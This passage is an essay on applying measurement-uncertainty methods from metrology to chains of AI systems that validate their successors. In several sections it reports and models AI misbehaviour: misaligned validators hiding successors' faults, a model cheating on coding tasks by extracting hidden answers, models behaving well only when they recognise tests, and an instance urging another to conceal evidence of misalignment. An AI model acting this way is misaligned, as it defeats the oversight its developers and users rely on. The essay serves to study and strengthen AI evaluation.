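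NIST had a shared bias of this sort in its mass measurements. *New Assignment of Mass Values and Uncertainties to NIST Working Standards* (Davis, 1990) explains that the values of NIST's working standards were about 0.17 milligrams per kilogram too high. People had suspected this for some time, and NIST removed the discrepancy on 1 January 1990. The discrepancy had mattered little in practice, but customers could not have detected it by comparing their NIST-calibrated weights with each other.

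Davis provisionally kept an uncertainty of 0.09 milligrams per kilogram, at three standard deviations, for a possible offset common to all NIST mass measurements. That was nearly three times the 0.033 he gave for the long-term stability of the working standards. Mass measurements today still share an uncertainty from the top of the calibration chain. BIPM gives the 2026 consensus value of the kilogram a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

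An offset at the top of these mass chains passes down once, but in the AI example the bias accumulates because every link repeats the same biased comparison.

### Where the formula stops working

The GUM's formula treats the measurement model as a straight line near the measured values. The National Physical Laboratory's *Data science for the SI* points to a Monte Carlo method for models where this approximation isn't accurate enough. A computer draws a value for each input from its probability distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty.

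The straight-line approximation can understate the upper end of the range for the deception rate, which is the end that matters for safety. Suppose experts judge that the validator's sensitivity to natural faults could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The approximation puts the true deception rate between 2.2% and 4.5%, but recalculating it at each end of the sensitivity range gives 2.5% and 5.1%.

A verdict raises a different problem because it is not a sum of small errors. JCGM (2023) lists a separate document for conformity assessment, whose methods can give the probability that a single accepted item is faulty. But in a validation chain, the accepted item also helps make the next decision.

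If a laboratory's standard weight is a milligram too heavy, the weights calibrated against it will be wrong by about a milligram, but the error won't make the next laboratory's staff less careful. A misaligned AI system that passes validation might inspect its successor carelessly or deliberately hide its successor's faults. Wrongly passing one system could therefore change the error rates of every later link.

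### When a misaligned system becomes the validator

A simple model gives an idea of the size of this risk. It makes these assumptions:

- The first validator is sound.
- Each new candidate has a 10% chance of being misaligned, regardless of what happened earlier, as long as the chain is still sound.
- A sound validator catches 80% of misaligned candidates and passes every sound one.
- If a validator rejects a candidate, the developer tries another from the same process until one passes.
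- Once a misaligned system passes, the chain never recovers, and every later system is misaligned.

Of 1,000 candidates, 900 are sound and pass. Another 100 are misaligned, of which 20 pass. The validator therefore accepts 920 systems, and 2.2% of them are misaligned. The chance that all five accepted systems are sound is 0.978 to the fifth power, or about 90%, which leaves a chance of about 10% that the chain has become unsound. With *m* for the share of misaligned candidates, *d* for the share of them that validators catch, and *n* for the number of generations, the general formula is

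*P* = 1 − [(1 − *m*) / (1 − *md*)]ⁿ

So after five generations of fairly good validation, the newest system is about as likely to be misaligned as a single unchecked candidate. Without validation, the chance would be 41%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance that the fifth accepted system is misaligned |
|---|---|
| None | 10.4% |
| Validators catch 40% of misaligned candidates | 27.6% |
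| The share they catch falls in equal steps from 80% at the first link to 40% at the fifth | 19.5% |
| Validators also reject 5% of sound candidates | 10.9% |
| A misaligned validator passes every candidate, but the next candidate still has only a 10% chance of being misaligned | 2.4% |

False alarms hardly affect the risk, although the developer spends time and money on them. A lower detection rate raises the risk a great deal, and the previous section gave reasons to expect detection rates to fall as systems become more capable.

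The last row changes the result most. If a misaligned validator is useless but does no sabotage, nine out of ten candidates it approves are still sound, and the chain usually recovers at the next link. The 10% figure requires sabotage, such as a misaligned system rejecting sound successors or secretly changing how the developer trains them. Real cases could fall in between. A system that sometimes lies about failed tasks might still report other systems' lies accurately, and human reviewers might notice sabotage.

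Nobody knows the right values for the 10% and the 80%, or how misaligned validators would behave. A developer could still use the model to see which assumption most needs evidence. Here that would be the one about misaligned validators, which developers could study by giving models with planted faults a validation task.

### Shared blind spots and second looks

Correlation between the links made the score more uncertain, but it lowers the chance that at least one link fails. In the model, each link has a 2.2% chance of failing by accepting a misaligned system. The chance of at least one failure among the five links is 10.4% if failures are independent, and 2.2% if the links always succeed or fail together.

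But a lower average risk is not always reassuring. Suppose there is an 80% chance that every validator in the chain catches all misaligned candidates, and a 20% chance that they share a blind spot and catch none. Each validator still catches 80% on average. The overall chance of an unsound chain falls to 8.2%, but it is 41% if the blind spot exists, and adding another validator with the same blind spot would not reduce that 41%.

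Within a single link, a second validator helps less when its misses are correlated with the first's, and not at all when they are identical. Suppose two validators each miss 20% of misaligned candidates, and the developer rejects any candidate that either of them flags. Together they miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same candidates.

| Relation between the two validators' misses | Both miss | Chance of an unsound chain after five generations |
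|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 2.2% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 6.4% |
| Identical | 20% | 10.4% |

An independent second validator would therefore reduce the risk by almost four-fifths, but it would also increase false alarms. If each validator independently flags 5% of sound candidates by mistake, the developer will reject nearly 10% of them.

Developers can check for overlap by counting the reference cases that both validators miss. If the misses are independent, both validators should miss about 4 out of 100 faulty cases. A count of 15 would be strong evidence against independence. But two validators might miss different planted faults and still miss the same natural ones, so the estimate has the same weakness as any calibration on planted faults.

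A developer can multiply the miss rates of several tests only if the tests are independent. Three independent tests that each miss 20% of faults together miss 0.8%. But if all three depend on the system behaving normally when someone is watching, a system that recognises tests might pass them all.

### What a clean record can show

Sometimes a validator tests a system 1,000 times and finds no failures. The best estimate of the failure rate may then be close to zero, but the usual formula for the standard uncertainty of a proportion gives exactly zero, which is absurd. Statisticians instead look for the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

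(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

If a system completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, developers can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3% in the situations they tested. They can estimate this limit with a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean runs. To lower the limit to one in a million, they would need about three million clean runs.

The rule assumes that the validator catches every failure. If it catches only 60% of failures, the limit rises to 0.5%, and if it catches 10%, to 3%. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Repeating each of 50 tasks 20 times gives 1,000 runs, but if the system nearly always behaves the same way on the same task, they provide little more evidence than 50 runs would, and the limit would be about 6%.

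Even with perfect detection and independent runs, the rule applies only to the kinds of situations that the tests sample. For example, a thousand clean runs on short programs give no upper bound on how often a system would deceive users about hospital software.

The same reasoning applies to the chain's own history. Suppose a developer has completed five links and later investigations have found no misaligned system among those accepted. The exact calculation (the shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers) gives a 95% limit of 45% on the failure rate per link, so the process could still fail almost half the time. The developer would need about 60 links without a failure to bring the limit below 5%. Confidence in the chain therefore has to come mainly from calibrating each link.

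### Entries that depend on judgement

A budget for one link of a validation chain would contain both types of evaluation.

| Entry | Likely type | Possible basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flags on the new system | A | Counting statistics |
| Sensitivity and specificity on reference cases | A | Counting statistics |
| Variation between runs of the validator | A | Repeated runs |
| Errors in the labels | A or B | Independent relabelling, or the labellers' own estimate |
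| Difference between planted and natural faults | Mostly B | Expert judgement, with a few faults discovered by accident |
| Change in error rates when the new system is more capable | Mostly B | Extrapolation from earlier generations |
| Difference between behaviour in tests and in use | Mostly B | Judgement, with evidence from monitoring |
| Correlation between links | A or B | Shared errors on reference cases, or knowledge of shared training data |

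Type A entries are easier to reduce, because developers can run more tests. In the deception example, they came to 0.65 percentage points. The judgement that sensitivity to natural faults lies between 40% and 80% would add a Type B entry of about 0.66 points, as large as all the others together.

At NIST, Doiron and Stoup often set the limit on an effect at a value they had never seen it exceed. They tried not to do this for the largest entries in an uncertainty budget, because such limits depend on the estimator's experience and optimism. If a worst-case estimate turned out to be large, they used calibration records instead or ran an extra experiment.

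They had good reason to be careful. They had taken the uncertainty in a steel block's expansion coefficient from the US gauge block standard, which allows a variation of ±1 millionth per degree. Then a 20-inch block arrived with a coefficient well outside the pattern of their earlier measurements, and they doubled the allowance to ±2 millionths per degree for long blocks without thermal expansion data. An AI validator often has no record of earlier measurements yet for the large Type B entries, and any records will be short because there have been only a few past generations. A standard deviation estimated from five links is uncertain by about 35%.

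People preparing a budget also have to avoid counting an effect twice, as JCGM warns. If a developer varies the wording of a validator's instructions between runs, the scatter of the results already includes its effect. Adding a separate Type B entry for wording would then overstate the uncertainty.

Judgements can at least be explicit enough for others to challenge. Doiron and Stoup recall a draft uncertainty statement by C. H. Meyers, who had measured the heat capacity of ammonia. He offered to bet money at even odds that his value was correct to 2 parts in 10,000, and promised to eat the apparatus and drink the ammonia if it was wrong by more than 1 part in 1,000. The editorial board at NIST's predecessor rejected the wording. By JCGM's method for even odds, Meyers's bet corresponds to a standard uncertainty of about 3 parts in 10,000, which implies a chance of less than one in a thousand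 that his value was wrong by more than 1 part in 1,000.

### Confidence in safety cases

In AI, the nearest equivalent to a complete uncertainty budget is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Assigning a probability to every claim and combining the probabilities would give a total confidence, much as an uncertainty budget gives a total uncertainty.

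Confidence in a main claim can be much lower than confidence in each of the smaller claims it rests on, depending on how those claims are related. Suppose the main claim needs ten smaller claims to be true, and experts have 95% confidence in each. If the smaller claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 60%. If they can only be false together, it is 95%, and if no two can be false at once, it is 50%.

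In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that an AI model cannot give criminals dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, although trying to do so could improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they proposed using language models instead of human experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel gives estimates over several rounds. Those estimates would be Type B entries. Close agreement between the models would be weak evidence of accuracy if they had learned from similar data, because they could make the same errors, just as two validators with the same blind spots would miss the same problems.

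Engineers in other fields have had trouble with such calculations too. In a 2017 paper in *Safety Science*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They found little evidence that the methods gave trustworthy results, and showed that the methods could give implausible ones. Proponents had usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of testing whether confidence scores predicted which systems were safe.

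Developers of a validation chain could run a small version of that test. Before each link, they could record their probability that a later, more expensive investigation would overturn the verdict, then investigate a random sample of accepted and rejected candidates. If they gave each of 100 investigated verdicts a 5% chance of reversal and investigators overturned 20, their confidence was too high. A single chain would take far too long to produce 100 verdicts on whole systems, but developers could reach that number by judging particular behaviours or versions saved during training.

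## Why stated uncertainties are often too small

Physicists have run a version of that test on their own results for more than a century. They publish a value with a stated error, and years later someone measures the same quantity more accurately. Their record is the best evidence on the proposal's fourth premise, that stated uncertainties are believable.

### Physical constants

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, reviewed past measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants, such as the speed of light, and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old one. This happened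 between 10% and 40% of the time, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the old uncertainties had been right.

The 2% figure holds only if the new result is exact. If the new measurement were as uncertain as the old one, we would expect about 10%, so the bottom of the range is weak evidence of a problem, but the top is much harder to explain this way.

Past estimates of the speed of light show how a whole field can go wrong together. In *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, Bokulich and Bocchi describe how Raymond Birge, a Berkeley physicist, compiled recommended values for the physical constants. In 1929 he recommended 299,796 ± 4 kilometres per second. In 1941 he averaged eight more recent results and got 299,776 ± 4, which is about 16 below today's value of 299,792.458. Birge's 4 was a "probable error", which gives even odds that the true value lies within it. That corresponds to a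 standard uncertainty of about 5.9, so an error at least that large should occur about once in 180 cases.

Birge had good reasons for his confidence. Six investigators had produced the eight results using four completely different methods, and the results agreed. He later wrote that one would hardly expect their systematic errors to all have the same direction and roughly the same size, yet they did. Agreement between several AI validators could mislead a developer in the same way, even if the validators used different methods.

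### How often measurements disagree

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, studied a much larger set of data, about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided the gap between them by their combined standard uncertainty. For example, results of 10.0 ± 0.3 and 11.0 ± 0.4 are 1.0 apart and have a combined uncertainty of 0.5, so they disagree by two standard uncertainties. The table gives the share of pairs that disagreed by more than two, three and five standard uncertainties.

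| Measurements | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Key comparisons between national metrology institutes | 23% | 13% | 6.2% |
| All comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

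Large disagreements are far more common than under a normal distribution. To cover 95% of the disagreements in key comparisons, we would need 5.7 standard uncertainties instead of the usual 2. Even if the uncertainty budgets for AI validators were as good as those of national metrology institutes, their 95% intervals would have to be two or three times as wide. In the earlier example, the interval around the 3.4% deception rate would widen from roughly 2–5% to something like 0–6% or 0–7%.

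The shape of these distributions also affects how uncertainties combine. Bailey's data lie close to a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal distribution in the middle but has much longer tails. A Cauchy distribution has no standard deviation, and the widths of independent Cauchy errors add. Five independent links with a width of 2 points each would therefore give a total width of 10 points, compared with 4.5 under the square-root rule. In the last section, the total reached 10 only when the errors were fully correlated.

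How well an institute estimates its uncertainty seems to depend heavily on what it measures. Bailey looked separately at the six national institutes with the most experience of key comparisons in physical quantities such as mass, length and electricity. Their disagreements in those fields were close to normally distributed, with gaps of more than three standard uncertainties in perhaps 1% of pairs. When the same institutes measured mercury in salmon or chromium in steel, the distribution again had long tails. Measuring a deception rate is surely more like measuring mercury in salmon than measuring a kilogram, because the sample is complicated and the procedure has many steps where something can go wrong.

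### Where the missing error comes from

Some errors come from causes nobody has thought of. Bailey's example is LEP, a particle accelerator where physicists measured the mass of the Z boson. For its first five years, nobody knew that leakage current from a local electric railway was flowing through the accelerator's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnetic field, so no uncertainty budget included the effect. Physicists look for such effects by varying every condition they can and checking whether the result changes, but they can never change all the equipment, methods, theory and people at once.

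People are also too sure of their own estimates. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when researchers ask people for a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value typically falls outside it 20% to 45% of the time. This holds for experts as well as lay people. Weather forecasters are an exception, probably because they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who estimates how a validator's sensitivity will change with the next generation of AI has neither advantage.

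Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a distribution that allows for this overconfidence. It assumes that the true standard deviation is the stated one multiplied by a factor that varies from case to case but is never below 1. When fitted to past physical and environmental measurements, the distribution implies that about 25% of results are off by more than two stated standard deviations. For projections of population and energy use, it implies almost 50%. The largest entries in an AI uncertainty budget would often be projections too, since they apply error rates from earlier systems to a new one.

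Another cause is that the accepted value influences when experimenters stop looking for faults. Bokulich and Bocchi recount an explanation that Birge heard from his colleague Ernest Lawrence. A new precision experiment usually has many faults at first, and its results are far from the accepted value. The experimenter hunts for faults until the result comes close to that value, then stops, leaving the remaining faults in place. AI developers could easily do the same if they debugged a validator whenever it gave a higher measurement of deception than the previous one, but not when it gave a lower one.

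This pull cannot be the main reason for the long tails, though. In comparisons between laboratories, participants don't know what value to expect, and their disagreements are the largest in the table. Bailey concludes that expectations probably make physics results look more consistent than they are.

Birge advised rejecting outliers before averaging the remaining observations, but later researchers pointed out that this makes the remaining results look more certain than they are. *Systematic errors in physical constants* sharply criticizes one set of calculated errors as having no relation to the real errors.

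Some small uncertainties are deliberate. CODATA, the committee that took over Birge's work, prefers narrow uncertainties to safe ones, as Bokulich and Bocchi explain, because wide margins would hide discrepancies between experiments, and those discrepancies lead to discoveries. That policy is sensible for people who can wait for the next experiment, but a developer deciding whether to release an AI system needs a margin wide enough to contain the true value. An uncertainty budget should make clear which of these purposes it serves.

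Understated uncertainty also makes further investigation look less worthwhile. In a simple example from Hammitt and Shlyakhter, going ahead with a decision pays 1 − *θ* and holding back pays nothing. The unknown *θ* is equally likely to lie anywhere between −*s* and *s*. Going ahead pays on average, but it is a mistake if *θ* turns out to be above 1. When *s* is greater than 1, finding out *θ* in advance is worth

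*s*/4 + 1/(4*s*) − 1/2

If *s* is really 3, this comes to 0.33. Someone who thinks *s* is 1.5 will calculate 0.04, and someone who thinks it is 1 or less will see no reason to investigate. Hammitt and Shlyakhter caution that overconfidence doesn't always have this effect, but they expect it in many decisions about risk. A developer who trusts a clean audit too much would probably skip the tests that could overturn it.

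### One key comparison, from protocol to result

Metrologists check laboratories' own estimates of their accuracy through key comparisons, in which national institutes measure the same object without knowing each other's results and then publish how far apart those results were. *Key comparison of 1 kg stainless steel mass standards* (Becerra, Borys and colleagues, 2014) reports one that took place in 2011 and 2012.

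BIPM ran the comparison, and sixteen institutes took part. The organisers excluded any laboratory that had had stainless steel kilograms calibrated at BIPM in the previous twelve months. They divided the rest into four groups and sent two steel weights round each group. Each laboratory had three weeks to weigh them, a week to send them on and four weeks to report. Its report had to give the mass of each weight, the difference between the two masses, and a full uncertainty budget on a common template. BIPM measured the weights before they left and after they returned.

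These were the reported values for one weight in the fourth group.

| Laboratory | Date | Micrograms above 1 kg | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPM | August 2011 | 831 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | October 2011 | 841 | 11 |
| Switzerland | November 2011 | 813 | 14 |
| Austria | December 2011 | 836 | 16 |
| India | February 2012 | 728 | 13 |
| BIPM | May 2012 | 848 | 9 |

The weight became slightly heavier between BIPM's two measurements, so the organisers corrected every result for drift. They then applied a chi-squared test, which divides each deviation by its uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up. For this weight the total was 62.1, and anything above 9.49 counted as inconsistent. Without the Indian result, the total fell to 3.0.

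The organisers asked the Indian laboratory several times to check its figures, without telling it the size or direction of the discrepancy. The laboratory found no numerical error and kept its result. A faulty reference standard would barely affect the measured difference between the two weights, because its error cancels. But the Indian laboratory measured a difference of 1,474 micrograms, while BIPM measured 1,506 before the tour and 1,503 after. Becerra and colleagues attribute the deviation to the laboratory's measurement capability.

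The participants voted on how to calculate the reference values, and the calculation left out the Indian results. The final report still lists the Indian laboratory by name, with a deviation of −112.5 micrograms and an expanded uncertainty of 24.6 micrograms. The deviation should be smaller than the expanded uncertainty, but it was 4.6 times as large. South Africa's institute narrowly passed after revising its values, with a deviation 0.99 times its expanded uncertainty. The other fourteen participants' results agreed well.

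Before the comparison, the Indian laboratory's uncertainty of 13 micrograms would not have looked suspicious, since the others claimed between 7 and 21. Readers could not have found the problem from the laboratory's uncertainty budget alone, and it came to light only because other laboratories measured the same weight.

A comparison of this kind can miss an error that all the participants share. On average, the institutes' values were 9.8 micrograms below BIPM's, with a standard uncertainty of 3.6 micrograms. The gap was 15.7 micrograms for institutes whose national kilograms BIPM had last calibrated more than five years earlier, and 2.9 micrograms for the others. But all the institutes had taken their values from BIPM, so an error there, like the 35-microgram offset later found in its working standards, would not show up as a disagreement between them.

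### Proficiency tests and accreditation

Ordinary laboratories have a simpler version, the proficiency test, in which an organiser sends out samples without revealing their values and scores the answers. A common score is the laboratory's deviation from the assigned value divided by the combined standard uncertainty. By convention, a score above 3 or below −3 is unsatisfactory. A laboratory can therefore fail by being inaccurate, or by being moderately inaccurate and claiming too small an uncertainty.

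In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one participant reported 139,352 becquerels per kilogram with an uncertainty of 0.82, or about six parts in a million. Bailey calls this an apparently obvious mistake, and it produced the largest disagreement in his data on laboratories. The stated uncertainty covered only some possible errors and assumed that the rest of the measurement had been done correctly.

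Accreditation makes these checks mandatory. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, assessors check that a laboratory evaluates its measurement uncertainty and takes part in comparisons where suitable ones exist. These requirements have not made disagreement rare, as Bailey's table shows, but they give a laboratory and its customers a record of past deviations, which they can use to judge how much to add to the next stated uncertainty.

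### Joint tests of AI systems

The nearest AI equivalent is joint testing by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies formed in 2024. In a pilot that November, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led tests of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered general knowledge, several languages and the model's tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text.

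In a later, larger exercise, institutes tested two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts about subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Human reviewers and an AI judge assessed the answers. The effectiveness of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied by language.

That exercise compared languages more than laboratories. If the institute responsible for Malay finds weaker safeguards than the one responsible for French, the models may behave worse in Malay, or the reviewers may have been stricter. At least two institutes would have to test the same language independently to separate these explanations. Without that overlap, no institute could learn how far its results were from a common value, or whether its stated uncertainty covered the difference.

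A real key comparison would be fairly easy to organise for AI. Every participant could receive an exact copy of the model at once, without the shipping delays and drift that affect physical standards. Each institute would measure the same narrowly defined rate with its own validator and submit an uncertainty budget before seeing anyone else's result. Suppose one reported a deception rate of 3.4% ± 0.65 and another 7.0% ± 0.7. The gap would be 3.8 combined standard uncertainties, which would occur by chance only about once in 6,000 comparisons if both budgets were right. At least one budget would almost certainly have omitted or underestimated a source of uncertainty. The institutes would also need to report which AI judges they had used, because a shared judge could make them agree on a wrong answer.

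### When the scoring rule outweighs the statistics

Individual evaluators already state uncertainties for some AI results. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, did so for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The measurand was the 50% time horizon, the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

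The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
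| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The interval in the top row is wide, yet the highest estimate is almost seven times the interval's upper end. The interval reflects how much the estimate might change because the tasks provide limited evidence, but it assumes a fixed scoring rule. More tasks would narrow it without bringing the three estimates together. Choosing a rule partly defines the measurand, since a model that completes a task by cheating may or may not have been able to do it honestly.

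For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had reported a single result of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A reader who saw only the 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol would have assumed that it was just as well founded. METR published all three figures and warned that none was a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. In metrological terms, METR replaced an unreliable Type A result with a Type B judgement.

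Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, argue that asking what could have gone wrong with a measurement is valuable even when the inquiry doesn't produce a number. METR's report is a good example, because its explanation of why the figures disagree is more useful than any of the intervals. In a validation chain, an honest account of the doubts can stop people from relying on a bad number, but nobody can enter it in a formula and pass it to the next link.

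Nothing in METR's description of its arrangement with OpenAI requires an outside evaluator to state an uncertainty. The description covers access to the model, confidentiality and OpenAI's right to review the text. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### A car that recognised its test

Unlike a kilogram weight, some products behave differently during a test. The best-known case is Volkswagen's diesel cars.

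In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on American roads with portable analysers on board. Two were Volkswagens, and both had met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

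Even if every instrument in the test laboratory was perfectly calibrated, an uncertainty of 5% would have applied only to emissions measured there. People wanted to know about emissions on the road, and the 5% did not include the difference between the two. Repeating the test would not have revealed that difference.

The European Union began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017. It initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and later reduced this to 1.5 times, with the extra 0.5 allowing for the uncertainty of the portable equipment. Regulators accepted a less precise measurement so that they could measure emissions in actual driving.

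### AI systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected emissions tests, but an AI system can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. In 2026, METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the test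 environment.

To estimate how far the results of a safety test are off, evaluators need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. These figures don't measure that. A model can recognise a test and behave no differently, or it can suspect one without mentioning it, so 13% is neither an error rate nor an upper limit on one.

Suppose an agent deceives its user after 5% of failed tasks in real use, but recognises 80% of tests and never deceives in those. Evaluators will measure a rate of 1%. After 10,000 tests, the standard uncertainty from counting will be about 0.1 percentage points, so the true rate will be about 40 standard uncertainties above the measured rate. With only 100 tests, the stated uncertainty would be larger, so the result would be less misleading.

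An error like this does not average out like random noise, because it pushes most results in the same direction. Validators that rely on the same sort of test are likely to share it, and it may grow from one generation to the next as systems get better at telling tests from real use. It also makes a clean record much weaker evidence. If a system with 1,000 clean runs recognised 900 of them as tests and behaved well in all of those, only the other 100 would be evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from about 0.3% to about 3%.

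Developers can't safely correct for the error by always assuming the true rate is higher. A system that believes a test is a game might misbehave more than it would in real use, and one that mistakes real users for testers might behave better with them than its designers expect.

METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI detected and reported it and so would probably have noticed something worse as well. A later model with far fewer visible faults might worry METR more, since it could have learned to hide its faults.

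### Tests that the system does not expect

The road tests worked because the cars' software did not detect them. Evaluators can similarly build unannounced tests from real sessions, with the same tools, files and untidy instructions that users provide. If a system then behaves worse than it did in the standard tests, the difference roughly measures the missing error. If it behaves the same, the evaluators still have to consider whether it detected these tests too.

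Checking a random sample of real use at least partly avoids that difficulty. Suppose a validator flags 30 of 10,000 failed tasks in tests and 90 of 10,000 in real use, and the tasks are otherwise comparable. The rates are 0.3% and 0.9%, and the difference of 0.6 percentage points has a standard uncertainty of about 0.11 percentage points. A developer could then use a measurement instead of a guess for the budget entry that covers the difference between tests and real use. The validator would need a separate calibration for real sessions, where evidence such as a complete work log is often missing. Users' privacy would also limit what anyone could check.

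OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol and found incidents that it shared with METR, including attempts by the model to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Internal use gives a developer some evidence before public release, although employees' work may differ from customers'. But internal use cannot put a useful limit on faults that are very rare or that appear only in situations the company never meets. A system might also learn to behave well whenever it expects monitoring. METR says that traditional pre-release testing cannot establish whether this has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

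## Drift and recalibration

A validator's measured error rates can be wrong six months later. Laboratories have the same problem with their instruments, so they recalibrate them periodically. The proposal's fifth premise is that a validation chain could also be recalibrated, and that this would reveal drift and let people correct it.

The VIM defines instrumental drift as a gradual change in an instrument's indications caused by a change in the instrument itself. If a balance's reading falls because the sample is drying out, the balance has not drifted.

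### Check standards and control charts

Staff can't send a balance away for calibration every week. Between calibrations, they regularly measure an object called a check standard to see whether the readings change, and they plot the readings on a control chart. The chart has a line at the expected value and limits on either side, usually three standard deviations away.

Suppose readings of a check weight normally scatter with a standard deviation of 0.3 milligrams, which puts the limits at 0.9 milligrams above and below the line. The readings then start rising by 0.1 milligrams a month. A typical reading won't reach the upper limit for nine months, but staff will probably notice the trend sooner. The rate of drift also helps them decide when to calibrate next. If the balance is allowed an error of up to 2 milligrams and they set aside 0.6 for random scatter, drift will use up the remaining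 1.4 in 14 months, so calibrating once a year leaves a small margin.

A change in the balance and a change in the check weight can look the same on the chart, and they can also cancel out. If the balance drifted upward by 0.1 milligrams a month while the check weight lost the same amount to wear, the line would stay flat.

### How laboratories choose an interval

In 2007, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) jointly published *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments*. The guidelines describe five methods for deciding how often to recalibrate and say that none suits every instrument.

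| Method | How it sets the interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Lengthen the interval after a good result, shorten it after a bad one | The interval can become dangerously long |
| Control chart | Calculate it from the plotted drift and scatter | Staff need to know a lot about how the instrument varies |
| Time in use | Count hours of use instead of months | Some instruments deteriorate on the shelf |
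| "Black box" checks | Test critical properties often, and recalibrate fully after a failure | The instrument may fail in a way the check doesn't cover, and the checking device can drift too |
| Other statistics | Pool the records of many identical instruments | It takes a lot of work |

Under the staircase method, a laboratory might lengthen the interval if an instrument's error is within 80% of the permitted maximum, and shorten it if the error exceeds the maximum. *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022), the Spanish translation of the current ILAC and OIML guidelines, advises against fixed intervals unless a recognised standard or method prescribes one. It also recommends calibrating new equipment more often at first to detect any trend early. Every AI generation is new equipment, so a validation chain would rarely have the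 long record that justifies a long interval.

The value of a mass standard becomes more uncertain the longer it goes without recalibration. *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) reports that, in calibrations from 2011 to 2020, countries' platinum-iridium kilograms had changed by an average of 0.4 micrograms a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose an institute corrects for the average drift and starts with a calibration uncertainty of 4 micrograms. If its own kilogram drifts at a steady but unknown rate, the uncertainty after *t* years is √(4² + (1.5*t*)²), or about 10 micrograms after six years and 30 after twenty.

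This calculation uses drift rates measured against BIPM's own standards. Between 1992 and 2014, those standards were drifting as well.

### The kilogram from 1992 to 2014

The international prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder, defined the kilogram until a constant of nature replaced it in 2019. Handling could wear it, so BIPM staff rarely took it out of its safe. They used it between 1988 and 1992 to calibrate their working standards, then put it away for more than twenty years.

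During that time, BIPM staff maintained the kilogram on about ten working standards, which they compared only with each other. When some changed relative to the average, staff gave them new values based on the ones that seemed most stable. All the standards therefore gave the same kilogram at any moment. BIPM put the uncertainty at 2.3 micrograms in 1992 and had raised it to 7 micrograms by 2013, a Type B allowance for changes in mass that it couldn't fully track.

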